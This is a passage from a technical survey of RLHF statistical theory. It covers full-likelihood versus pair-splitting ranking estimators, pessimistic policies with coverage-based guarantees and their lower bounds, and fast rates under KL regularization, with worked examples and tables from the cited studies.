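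Zhu and colleagues compared the two estimators in a simulation with K = 4 and K = 9 and between 10 and 500 rankings. They drew three-dimensional features and the true parameter from Gaussian distributions, so the rewards were unequal. Both estimates converged. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for K = 9, as expected from the theory. For equal rewards, the variance ratios in the table imply that the full likelihood's root-mean-square error is 3% smaller for K = 4 and 6% smaller for K = 9.

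### Standard errors from split pairs

Statistical software that treats the split pairs as independent comparisons reports the wrong uncertainty. At equal rewards, the correct variance is (K+1)/3 times the reported value of 4Q⁻¹/n, which is 1.67 times for K = 4 and 3.33 times for K = 9. A nominal 95% interval for a reward difference would contain the true value about 87% of the time with rankings of four and 72% of the time with rankings of nine.

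The correction is simple, because the rankings themselves are still independent. Let J be the sum of σ′(θ̂·x) x xᵀ over all the pairs, as in the interval for one reward difference above, and let G_i be the split gradient from ranking i at θ̂. The corrected covariance is

J⁻¹ (Σ_i G_i G_iᵀ) J⁻¹.

This requires many more rankings than features, since the matrix in the middle has rank at most n.

### Naming only the best response

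Annotators might find it easier to name the best of K responses than to rank them all, but they would provide much less information. The calculation above shows that when the responses have equal rewards, a best-of-K choice is worth 2(K−1)/K random pairs, which is 1.5 for K = 4, 1.78 for K = 9 and never more than 2. Adding more responses hardly helps, because the choice doesn't show how the losing responses compare with one another. If annotators name the top three of nine in order, their answer is worth 5.2 random pairs, almost three times as much as the winner alone.

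Saha and Gopalan prove a similar result for an algorithm that chooses which items to compare next on the basis of earlier answers. In their problem there are N items, each with its own strength between 0 and 1, and no features. The algorithm must find a ranking that puts no item below another unless the lower item's strength exceeds the other's by less than ε. If annotators report only the winner of each set of K, the number of rounds required is of order

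(N/ε²) log(N/δ),

whatever the size of the sets, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this order. If annotators report the top m in order, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m.

One of their algorithms uses pair splitting to estimate each item's chance of beating a strong "pivot" item, which it includes in every set. To estimate item i's chance of beating item j, it takes the rounds that either item won and calculates i's share of those wins. After v such rounds, the probability that this share is too high by η or more is at most exp(−2vη²), and the same bound applies to underestimates. The bound still holds when the algorithm uses earlier winners to choose later sets.

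### An algorithm that benefits from longer rankings

Saha and Gopalan's guarantee improves with longer rankings, but it does not use features. For linear rewards, Lee and colleagues list three earlier guarantees, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, and none improves as the ranking length K grows. They set out to prove that longer rankings also help with linear rewards. In each of T rounds, their algorithm, M-AUPO, receives a random prompt and selects up to K responses for an annotator to rank. At the end, it outputs the greedy policy for its estimated reward.

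M-AUPO looks for a set of responses whose reward differences are still uncertain. In the pair-splitting version, the score of a set is

(1/m) Σ_pairs σ′(θ̂·x) xᵀH⁻¹x,

where m is the number of responses in the set and H adds up the curvature of all earlier comparisons. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair and adds one response at a time, as long as the score doesn't fall. Dividing by m, and not by the number of pairs, means that a larger set can have a higher score even if its average pair is less informative.

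If every set has K responses, the suboptimality of the final policy is at most of order

d/√(KT),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The leading term is the same for both fits. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality below order d/(K√T), which leaves a factor of √K between the two limits. The equal-reward calculation suggests that the upper limit has the right dependence on K. The lower bound uses parameters so small that all rewards are nearly equal, and in that case the information in a ranking grows in proportion to K, not K². The error should then fall as 1/√K.

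The leading term also has no factor that grows exponentially with B, such as the 1/γ in Lemma 3.1. In their proof, Lee and colleagues separate the warm-up rounds, in which some reward difference is still very uncertain, from the rest. Outside the warm-up, the greedy policy always chooses a response whose true reward is within 1 of the best. For gaps this small, the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.197, whatever B is.

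The exponential factor remains in a second term, which comes from the warm-up rounds. This term is of order d²e^{6B}/T for pair splitting and K⁴ times as large for the full likelihood. It shrinks faster than the leading term as T grows, but it starts out much larger. With five features, K = 5 and B = 1, the second term for pair splitting stays above the leading term for the first 20 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

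### Why splitting did better in experiments

Lee and colleagues tested both versions of M-AUPO on artificial data with five features, 100 prompts and 100 candidate responses. Both versions found better policies when K was larger. After 200 rounds with K = 5, the average suboptimality over 20 runs was 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with pair splitting.

This does not contradict the large-sample result, because M-AUPO does not compute a maximum-likelihood estimate. To keep the computation per round constant, it updates its parameter with a single gradient step per pick or per pair. The two versions also choose different sets of responses. The full-likelihood version must average over possible rankings when it scores a set, and Lee and colleagues attribute its worse result to errors in approximating that average. Its theoretical advantage, which would have to offset these errors, is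 small. For K = 5 at equal rewards, the variance ratio is 0.92, which lowers the root-mean-square error by 4%.

Chance may also explain part of the difference. One baseline always compares just two responses, so the full likelihood and pair splitting are the same for it, yet its results under the two labels were 0.14 and 0.13.

Lee and colleagues also ran the pair-splitting version on two datasets of real questions and answers, using 2,048 features from a frozen language model and rankings from a separate reward model. Performance again improved with K. They did not run the full-likelihood version on these data, so the experiment does not compare the two fits.

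Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, using a neural-network reward for simulated robot tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, ranked three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing, and the researchers fitted the reward to the rankings in both ways. The table gives the trained robot's average success rate over five random seeds.

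| Task | K | Full likelihood | Pair splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| Open a drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| Close a door | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| Close a door | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| Press a button | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Pair splitting had the higher average in six of the nine comparisons. Only the last difference was nominally significant (p = 0.045), and it was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.41). With standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, five seeds were too few to detect an advantage as small as the one the theory predicts.

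The same experiment also raises doubts about the value of longer rankings. With the same number of requests to the vision-language model, a reward trained on single pairs led to success rates of 89%, 39% and 38% on the three tasks, about the same as a reward trained on rankings. When all items have equal rewards, a ranking of five should contain at least as much information as five random pairs. Either the amount of preference data did not limit performance on these tasks, or the vision-language model's rankings contained less information than the Plackett–Luce model implies.

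### Do people rank as the model describes?

The efficiency results assume that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, which Wang and colleagues doubt. Their algorithm obtains independent comparisons by putting several copies of the same two items into one ranking. Under the model, each copy of item A gets fresh noise and can beat or lose to its copy of item B independently of the others. Wang and colleagues think a person is unlikely to judge identical copies independently, and they suggest that the savings from K-wise queries may be an artifact of the model.

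Long rankings may also be less reliable than short ones. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant because people find it hard to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. If noise increases with list length, a ranking is worth fewer random pairs than the table above shows.

The order in which annotators work also matters. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that they start with the best response. Suppose instead that they start by rejecting the worst, with probability proportional to exp(−reward), and then reject the worst of those remaining. In the example with strengths 4, 1 and 1, response a finishes last 11% of the time, compared with 7% under the Plackett–Luce model. Each pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so pair splitting converges to the correct lead of 1.39. The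 full likelihood converges to 1.35, because it uses the Plackett–Luce probabilities of whole rankings, which are now wrong. With enough rankings, even this small bias outweighs the full likelihood's lower variance.

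## When does an accurate reward estimate give a good policy?

A small data-norm error guarantees a good greedy policy only if the comparisons cover both the best policy and the greedy policy. The greedy policy depends on the noise in the estimate, and it tends to favour badly covered responses because those have the largest overestimates. A pessimistic policy maximizes the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage, so the comparisons need to cover only the best policy. The guarantees below are for policies that maximize reward without a KL penalty.

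### The greedy policy's bound

For a policy π, let φ̄(π) be the mean of φ(s,π(s)) over the prompts. The value of the policy is θ*·φ̄(π). Write π* for the best policy, π̂ for the greedy one, and z = φ̄(π*) − φ̄(π̂) for the gap between their average features. The greedy policy's suboptimality is then θ*·z. Since π̂ has the highest estimated value, θ̂·z cannot be positive. With Δ = θ̂ − θ*,

θ*·z = θ̂·z − Δ·z ≤ −Δ·z ≤ ‖Δ‖_Σ ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

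The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} is the coverage coefficient of z. In the earlier choice between (3, 0) and (1, 3), the estimate (1.2, 1.5) gives a bound of 4.7 on the policy's loss, which is actually 0.5.

A developer cannot compute this bound before fitting the reward, because z depends on the policy that the fit selects. A guarantee made in advance has to use the worst coefficient over every policy that a noisy estimate might select. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) draws the same contrast using density ratios instead of features. Its bound for the greedy policy depends on the worst coverage over a class of policies, while its bound for a pessimistic policy depends only on the coverage of the best policy in that class.

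Picking the response with the highest estimated reward becomes riskier as the number of responses grows, even if each estimate is no less accurate. Suppose that one response's reward is known to be exactly 1, and that every rival has a true reward of 0 but is estimated with independent normal error of standard deviation 0.5. The greedy policy picks the wrong response 2.3% of the time with one rival and 90% of the time with 100, although every estimate is unbiased. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate would lower the 90% to 0.3%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the basic case for this kind of pessimism, which is that an option with very few samples can look best by chance, even when the data contain many samples of a better one.

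### Four responses that defeat the greedy policy

In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which more data never helps the greedy policy. The problem has one prompt, four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the other one. They never compare a₄, the best response.

The table shows the case where n = 500, a₂ wins its one comparison with a₃, and a₁ wins 52.5% of its comparisons with a₂, which is its true win rate. The last two columns give the coverage coefficient of each response after subtracting a reference vector v from its features.

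| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Coefficient if v = features of a₃ | Coefficient if v = features of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 22.4 | 1.0 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 22.4 | 0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.4 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 22.4 |

The comparison between a₂ and a₃ is the only evidence about the first weight. The true reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, but a₂ wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, maximum-likelihood estimation increases the first weight until θ reaches its maximum length of 2. The estimated reward is then higher for a₁ than for a₄, and higher for a₂ than for a₃, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1.

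Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In their proof, they assume n > 500 and multiply the 26% chance of an upset by the chance of a further event, which they put at one half. A direct calculation gives a larger lower bound for every n. After an upset, the estimate of the first weight is positive unless a₁ beats a₂ so often that the length limit forces the two weights to trade off. The chance of that is at most about 2% for any n, so the expected loss is at least 0.26.

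This failure is consistent with the greedy bound. If the policy picks a₁, then z = (−1, 0, 0) and its coefficient is √n. The error in the first weight contributes |Δ₁|/√n to the data norm, so the product of the coefficient and the data norm is at least |Δ₁|, however many comparisons there are.

The earlier simulation of Lemma 3.1 used this problem, with n up to 500. The greedy policy did not become good as the data-norm error shrank, but the suboptimality of a pessimistic policy tended to zero.

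### The pessimistic policy

Let A = Σ_D + λI, and let f be the right-hand side of Lemma 3.1, so that ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ f with probability at least 1 − δ. The parameters within distance f of θ̂ form a confidence set. The pessimistic policy maximizes the lowest value that any parameter in this set allows:

Ĵ(π) = min over θ in the set of θ·(φ̄(π) − v).

This minimum has a closed form. For u = φ̄(π) − v, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far θ·u can fall below θ̂·u, and the parameter θ̂ − f A⁻¹u/‖u‖_{A⁻¹} attains the limit. Therefore

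Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{A⁻¹},

which is the estimated value minus a penalty for poor coverage. (Zhu and colleagues also require every θ in the set to have length at most B and entries that sum to zero. The closed form ignores these limits, so it can only be lower, and the proof below works for either version.)

For the four responses at n = 500, with v = 0, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and λ close to zero, f is 1.04. The penalty is about 23 for a₁ and a₂, 1.04 for a₄ and zero for a₃. The pessimistic values are about −22 for a₁ and a₂, −0.94 for a₄ and 0 for a₃. The policy therefore picks a₃ and loses 0.1. It would typically switch to a₄ only when f falls below 0.1, at about 54,000 comparisons. In the simulation, the loss vanishes by n = 500, which implies a smaller radius than this one.

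### The proof of Theorem 3.2

Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy π̂ satisfies

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2f ‖φ̄(π*) − v‖_{A⁻¹}.

The published statement leaves out the 2, which its constant C can absorb.

Suppose that the confidence set contains θ*, as it does with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting v shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so let J(π) = θ*·(φ̄(π) − v) be the shifted true value. Because θ* is in the set, the minimum over the set cannot exceed the true value:

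Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy π.

This holds for all policies at once, so it also holds for the policy that the algorithm selects. That policy maximizes Ĵ, which gives

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*).

The suboptimality is therefore at most J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), which depends on the best policy alone. With u = φ̄(π*) − v, the closed form gives

J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) = (θ* − θ̂)·u + f‖u‖_{A⁻¹} ≤ 2f‖u‖_{A⁻¹}.

One f‖u‖ comes from the error in the estimated value of π*, and the other is the penalty itself.

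The bound does not depend on how well the comparisons cover π̂. The algorithm subtracts a larger penalty from the estimated value of a poorly covered policy, then selects the policy with the highest remaining value. Greedy selection applies no penalty, so it can choose a policy because its value is overestimated.

The only fact about π* that the proof uses is that π* is among the candidates. Any other candidate π can take its place, which gives

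J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2f ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{A⁻¹}.

So if the best policy has poor coverage, the pessimistic policy still does about as well as, or better than, every policy that has good coverage. The same proof applies to rankings if the radius f is taken from the ranking bounds. It also applies to whole trajectories if the developer knows how actions lead from one state to the next. Zhan and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear rewards and recover Zhu and colleagues' result as a special case.

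### The reference vector decides what the policy falls back on

A policy whose average features equal v has no penalty, so by the last inequality, the pessimistic policy is at least as good with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is useful if v describes a policy that already works well, but a bad choice of v can make pessimism fail.

Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector, which in the four-response problem is that of a₂. The penalties then fall on a₃ and a₄, and the pessimistic policy picks a₂, or a₁ once n is large, losing at least 1 regardless of the single label. The greedy policy loses that much only about a quarter of the time. Theorem 3.2 still holds because the coefficient of a₄ relative to this v is about √n, so the bound doesn't shrink.

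With v = 0, pessimism succeeds because the first true weight happens to be negative. If that weight were 1, the best response would be a₁, and the pessimistic policy would pick a₃ or a₄ and lose at least 1. A single label can't determine which pair of responses is better, so the policy's choice between the pairs depends on v.

### No method can improve on the rate

Theorem 3.10 gives a lower limit for every method. Take all problems in which Σ_D has an inverse and ‖φ̄(π*)‖_{Σ⁻¹} is at most Λ. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n ≥ CdΛ², there is a feature map for which the worst-case expected suboptimality of any method is at least of order

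Λ√(d/n).

The pessimistic policy's upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way as the lower bound. It also has a factor of 1/γ that the lower bound lacks, so the two match up to constants only when γ is fixed.

The construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. Annotators compare a₁ and a₂ only with a₃, whose reward is zero, and a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involves a₁. For each prompt, the reward of a₁ is above or below that of a₂ by an amount Δ, and the policy has to pick the better one. Each prompt has about 6n/(dΛ²) labels on a₁, which is enough to detect only differences larger than order Λ√(d/n). For Δ of this size, any method therefore picks the wrong response on a constant fraction of the prompts and loses Δ each time. Assouad's lemma, a standard tool for combining many yes-or-no decisions into one bound, makes this argument precise.

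The sample-size condition in the theorem looks too weak for this proof. The proof keeps Δ below 1/(6d), which requires n > 12d³Λ². With 50 features and Λ = 2, that is more than 6 million comparisons.

Lower bounds like this already existed for data with numerical rewards. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proved that pessimism is optimal for a class of linear problems, up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) points out that this lower bound is too small by a factor of √d, because it considers only two possible problems, and that it applies only when Λ is constant. The 2022 paper's own lower bounds hold for families of problems with different values of Λ.

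### What pessimism requires

Computing the policy requires a confidence radius, which in Theorem 3.2 depends on γ, B and an unspecified constant. If the radius is too small, the confidence set may exclude θ*, in which case the guarantee fails. If it is too large, the policy stays close to the reference despite useful evidence for moving away from it. In the earlier example with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, f is about 1.9. Even if the best policy has a coefficient of 1, the theorem only bounds the loss by 3.9, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 2. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would take about 149 million comparisons.

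A correct radius protects against sampling noise but not against bias. If the true reward is not linear, more data shrinks the confidence set around the wrong parameter, so the penalty disappears while the error remains. *Pointwise or Pairwise* notes that pessimism then requires a useful upper bound on the approximation error, and a worst-case bound can be too crude. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that, with biased numerical ratings, a pessimistic policy can suffer a loss that does not go to zero, even when the ratings keep the options in the right order on average and the data cover the best policy well.

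Maximizing Ĵ is also harder than finding a greedy policy, which can choose its response to each prompt separately. The penalty is the norm of an average over prompts, so the best choice for one prompt depends on the choices for the others. If randomized policies are allowed, Ĵ is a concave function of the average features, and standard methods can maximize it over a short list of candidates per prompt, but language models have far too many possible responses to list them all. Penalizing each response separately is simpler and keeps the guarantee valid, but it makes the penalty larger. Suppose an uncovered feature is 1 above the reference for half the prompts and 1 below it for the other half. These differences cancel in the average, so they add nothing to the original penalty, but they do increase the separate penalties.

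Pessimism is unnecessary when the data cover every direction well. The gap z has length at most 2L, so the greedy policy's suboptimality is at most 2L‖Δ‖_Σ/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. If λ_min stays bounded away from zero, this bound falls as 1/√n. When all responses have the same penalty, the greedy and pessimistic policies make the same choice.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) applies pessimism to comparisons that an algorithm selects one after another. It replaces Σ_D with an estimate of the Fisher information and proves a similar bound, with an extra logarithm because the comparisons depend on earlier labels. In the paper's simulation, the greedy policy's suboptimality stayed constant while the estimation error fell. But the theorem assumes that the information matrix is positive definite in the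 limit. Under that assumption, the estimate converges in every direction, so the greedy policy's suboptimality must eventually vanish. The simulation therefore either breaks the assumption or stops too early to show the suboptimality vanishing.

It is uncertain how well real datasets cover the best policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites RLHF training in which responses became on average more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the initial policy. It concludes that learning the optimal policy from a fixed dataset is unlikely, but its argument uses density ratios, which can greatly overstate the problem for a linear reward. By contrast, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) describes the case in which pessimism helps most, where the data cover nearly optimal responses well and bad ones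 poorly. A policy that optimizes the estimated reward too hard can then end up choosing the bad ones.

### Pessimism in language models

An ordinary neural reward model outputs one number and no confidence set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that outputs a distribution over rewards, and derives the effective reward −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the distribution is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m − s²/(2β), so the penalty for uncertainty grows with the variance, whereas the penalty of Zhu and colleagues grows with the standard deviation. Several existing rules for combining an ensemble of reward models, such as taking the lowest reward, are limits or approximations of the same formula. In best-of-N selection, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes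 each response's reward by a measure of how atypical the response is.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, takes a trained reward model, finds the responses that the model ranks highest among n samples, and lowers their rewards relative to those of a reference policy. A second term in the loss requires the model to keep predicting the human choices in the dataset. This term serves the same purpose as the confidence set, since it excludes rewards that fit the data badly.

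Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarization with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the PPO-trained policy's summary to a human-written one, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

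Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries and the pessimistic one did not, as the theory predicts. But the best result with PET was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for the best alternative. In best-of-n selection on the summarization task, PET's advantage shrank from 9.8 points with 16 samples to 2.6 with 128.

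The guarantee for PET does not explain its most striking experimental result, the success of the unpenalized PPO policy. The guarantee compares the learned policy with other best-of-n policies, provided that the data cover them. A best-of-64 policy can have a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples from, while the unpenalized PPO policy reached a divergence of 114 from a closely related reference. PET's bound also grows with the square of the coverage coefficient, whereas the bound in Theorem 3.2 is proportional to the coefficient.

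## How does a KL penalty change the policy guarantee?

With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy's loss depends on the square of the reward error. A reward error of order √(d/n) then gives a loss of about d/(βn), which shrinks faster as the number of comparisons grows. This faster rate applies only once the reward error is smaller than β, and the comparisons must still cover the responses that the policy might favor. The loss here is the gap from the best policy under the penalized objective. If the goal is the highest reward without a penalty, the rate is again 1/√n.

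### The objective and its optimum

Write π_ref for the reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[ r*(s,a) − β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) ],

where r* is the true reward and the average runs over prompts s and responses a from π. Its maximizer is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β):

π_β(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r*(s,a)/β) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r*(s,a)/β).

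To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r*(s,a) = β log(π_β(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s). Substitute this into J. The reference policy cancels, and for each prompt the objective becomes

β log Z(s) − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_β(·|s) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. The same line gives the loss of every other policy:

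J(π_β) − J(π) = β E_s[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_β(·|s) ) ].

This identity is exact, however far π is from the optimum. Adding a constant c(s) to every reward under a prompt s multiplies Z(s) by exp(c(s)/β) and leaves π_β unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the reward level can't be determined from comparisons. With a linear reward, π_β is a log-linear policy with parameter θ*/β, apart from the fixed factor π_ref.

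### Why the loss is second order

Now let π̂ be the optimal policy for an estimated reward r̂, and let e = r̂ − r* be the reward error. Connect the two policies by a path, where π_t is the optimum for the reward r* + te and t runs from 0 to 1. For one prompt, define

F(t) = log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r*(s,a) + t e(s,a))/β ).

The first derivative of F is the mean of e under π_t, divided by β. The second is the variance of e under π_t, divided by β². Writing out the divergence gives KL(π̂ ‖ π_β) = F′(1) − F(1) + F(0), which equals the integral of tF″(t). By the loss identity,

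J(π_β) − J(π̂) = (1/β) E_s ∫₀¹ t Var_t(e) dt.

For small errors, the loss is about Var(e)/(2β), so halving the reward error divides the loss by about four. This is because the penalized policy changes smoothly with the reward, and a small change near the optimum barely lowers the objective. A greedy policy does not have this quadratic scaling, because an arbitrarily small change in the estimate can switch it from one response to another.

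With two responses, a uniform reference policy, β = 0.5 and a true reward gap of 1.0, the optimal policy picks the better response with probability σ(1.0/0.5) = 88.1%.

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.2% | 0.0051 |
| 0.9 | 85.8% | 0.0012 |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 90.0% | 0.00095 |
| 1.2 | 91.7% | 0.0034 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by about 3.6 when the estimate is too high and by 4.4 when it is too low. The factor would be exactly 4 if the variance were constant, but the variance falls as the policy concentrates on one response and rises as the policy approaches an even split.

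### From the reward error to d/(βn)

For a linear reward, e = Δ·φ with Δ = θ̂ − θ*. The variance of e under π_t is half of ΔᵀΣ_tΔ, where Σ_t is the average of x xᵀ over pairs of independent responses from π_t. Let C be a number for which vᵀΣ_t v ≤ C vᵀΣ_D v for every v and every t. This is the coverage ratio used earlier for a policy that moves away from the data, now taken over the whole path. Then

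J(π_β) − J(π̂) ≤ C‖Δ‖_Σ²/(4β).

In large samples with near-even choices, the squared data-norm error is about 4d/n, so the bound becomes Cd/(βn). More lopsided choices can raise the bound to Cd/(4βγn). Substituting the error bound from Lemma 3.1 instead gives a bound of order C(d + log(1/δ))/(βγ²n).

A small β makes this bound worse. Ignoring constants and coverage, d/(βn) is smaller than √(d/n) only when n exceeds d/β². With 4,096 features, this threshold is about 16,000 comparisons for β = 0.5, 410,000 for β = 0.1 and 10 million for β = 0.02. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best β values reported for InstructGPT.

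### Xiong and colleagues: pessimism and the slow rate

The first analysis of this objective with linear rewards did not find the fast rate. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a decomposition that holds for any comparison policy π:

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β E_s[KL(π ‖ π̂)].

The second term is the difficult one, because both the reward error and the policy π̂ depend on the same labels. Xiong and colleagues control it with pessimism, and give two versions for a fixed dataset. One subtracts a single penalty for the policy's average features, as Zhu and colleagues do, and then adds the KL penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most of order

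√( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) ) · ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_{Σ⁻¹},

when λ is negligible and v is the reference vector. The rate is the same as without a KL penalty, and again only π needs good coverage.

The other version penalizes each response's reward separately, so a developer can pass the penalized reward directly to PPO. The bound also keeps the negative KL term, but Xiong and colleagues do not use it to improve the rate.

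They also study training in rounds. In each round, the main policy is the KL-regularized optimum for the current maximum-likelihood reward, with no pessimism or bonus. A second policy supplies the other response in each pair. If the existing data have good coverage, the second policy can be the reference policy. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses the policy whose average features differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain direction, with a limit on the KL divergence between the two. The number of comparisons needed for a loss of ε still grows as 1/ε².

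The slow rate comes from bounding the first two terms of the decomposition separately, as earlier proofs did. With π = π_β, these terms add up to E_π̂[e] − E_π_β[e], the change in the average error as the policy moves from π_β to π̂. This change is second order in the error because the move is proportional to the error. In the two-response example with an estimated gap of 1.1, the separate bounds give 0.2, while the actual loss is 0.00095.

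### Zhao and colleagues: the fast rate in two stages

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved the second-order bound and built an algorithm on it. (Their Lemma 3.9 states an equality that is about twice the true loss for small errors. The upper bound that they draw from it is correct.)

The algorithm has two stages:

1. Sample m pairs of responses from the reference policy, collect labels, fit a reward and compute the optimal policy for it.
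2. Sample n more pairs from this intermediate policy, refit the reward to both sets of labels and output the new optimal policy.

The coverage condition compares any two rewards in the model class by their difference on a single response, after removing an offset that depends only on the prompt. The square of this difference must be at most D² times its average variance under the reference policy. For linear rewards, D² is at most the largest squared coverage coefficient of the centered features, which are φ(s,a) minus the reference policy's average features for that prompt. D² can be as low as order d if the reference policy spreads well over the feature space.

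For rewards between 0 and B, a loss of order ε requires

m of order D² e^B log(N/δ)/β² and n of order e^B log(N/δ)/(βε).

N is the number of reward functions needed to closely approximate every function in the class. For a linear reward model with d weights, log N is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

The first stage is meant to bring the reward error below β for every response. Once the error is that small, the intermediate policy's probabilities are within a factor of e⁴ of those of every policy on the path to the optimum. Labels from the second stage therefore cover the path, and D² does not multiply the second sample size. But the first stage can still need more labels than the second. With D² = 50 and β = 0.1, it does until ε falls below β/D² = 0.002, ignoring constants.

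Zhao and colleagues also give a version that limits density ratios instead of reward differences. The limit is the largest factor by which any policy within a KL divergence of 2B/β of the reference makes a response more likely than the reference does. The number of comparisons still grows as 1/ε, but this factor now multiplies the entire count.

A lower bound shows when the fast rate is possible. For β < 1/4 and ε < 1/256, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least of order

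min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

comparisons. The first term is the smaller one only when ε is below β. For a coarser target, no method can avoid the 1/ε² requirement in the worst case, so the penalty gives no statistical advantage.

### Greedy sampling without optimism or pessimism

Later work obtained the fast rate under weaker conditions, at first by using confidence bounds. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that earlier 2025 work had reached a 1/ε sample size from fixed data with pessimism, and logarithmic total loss over T rounds with optimism, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues show that neither correction is needed for these rates. "Greedy" here means sampling from π̂, the KL-regularized optimum for the maximum-likelihood reward, rather than always taking the top response.

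Their argument rests on a limit that the penalty imposes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every candidate optimum

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ≤ exp(1/β).

No candidate can move arbitrarily far from the reference, so data that cover the reference also cover all candidates, up to a factor that depends on β. For a fixed dataset, Wu and colleagues guarantee a loss of at most ε with

n ≥ 6 exp(2/β + 1) C_ref log(N/δ)/(βε).

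Here C_ref is the largest factor by which a pair of responses is more likely under the reference policy than in the data. It equals 1 if the annotators compared responses from the reference policy. In the online version, each round compares one response from the current π̂ with one from the reference. The total loss over T rounds is of order exp(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ), where d_E, the eluder dimension, measures how often earlier comparisons can fail to predict a new one. For linear rewards, d_E grows only logarithmically with T.

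These guarantees are consistent with the earlier problem in which a greedy policy fails on four responses. Suppose the reference policy in that problem is uniform, β = 0.5, and the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ goes the wrong way. The plug-in policy then puts 94% of its probability on the two bad responses and loses 0.89, while the reference policy itself would lose only 0.22. The theorem does not rule out this loss, because annotators never compared a₄, so C_ref is infinite.

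### How large are the exponential factors?

The sample size for fixed data has the right order in ε, but its constant grows very quickly as β falls.

| β | (6/β) exp(2/β + 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

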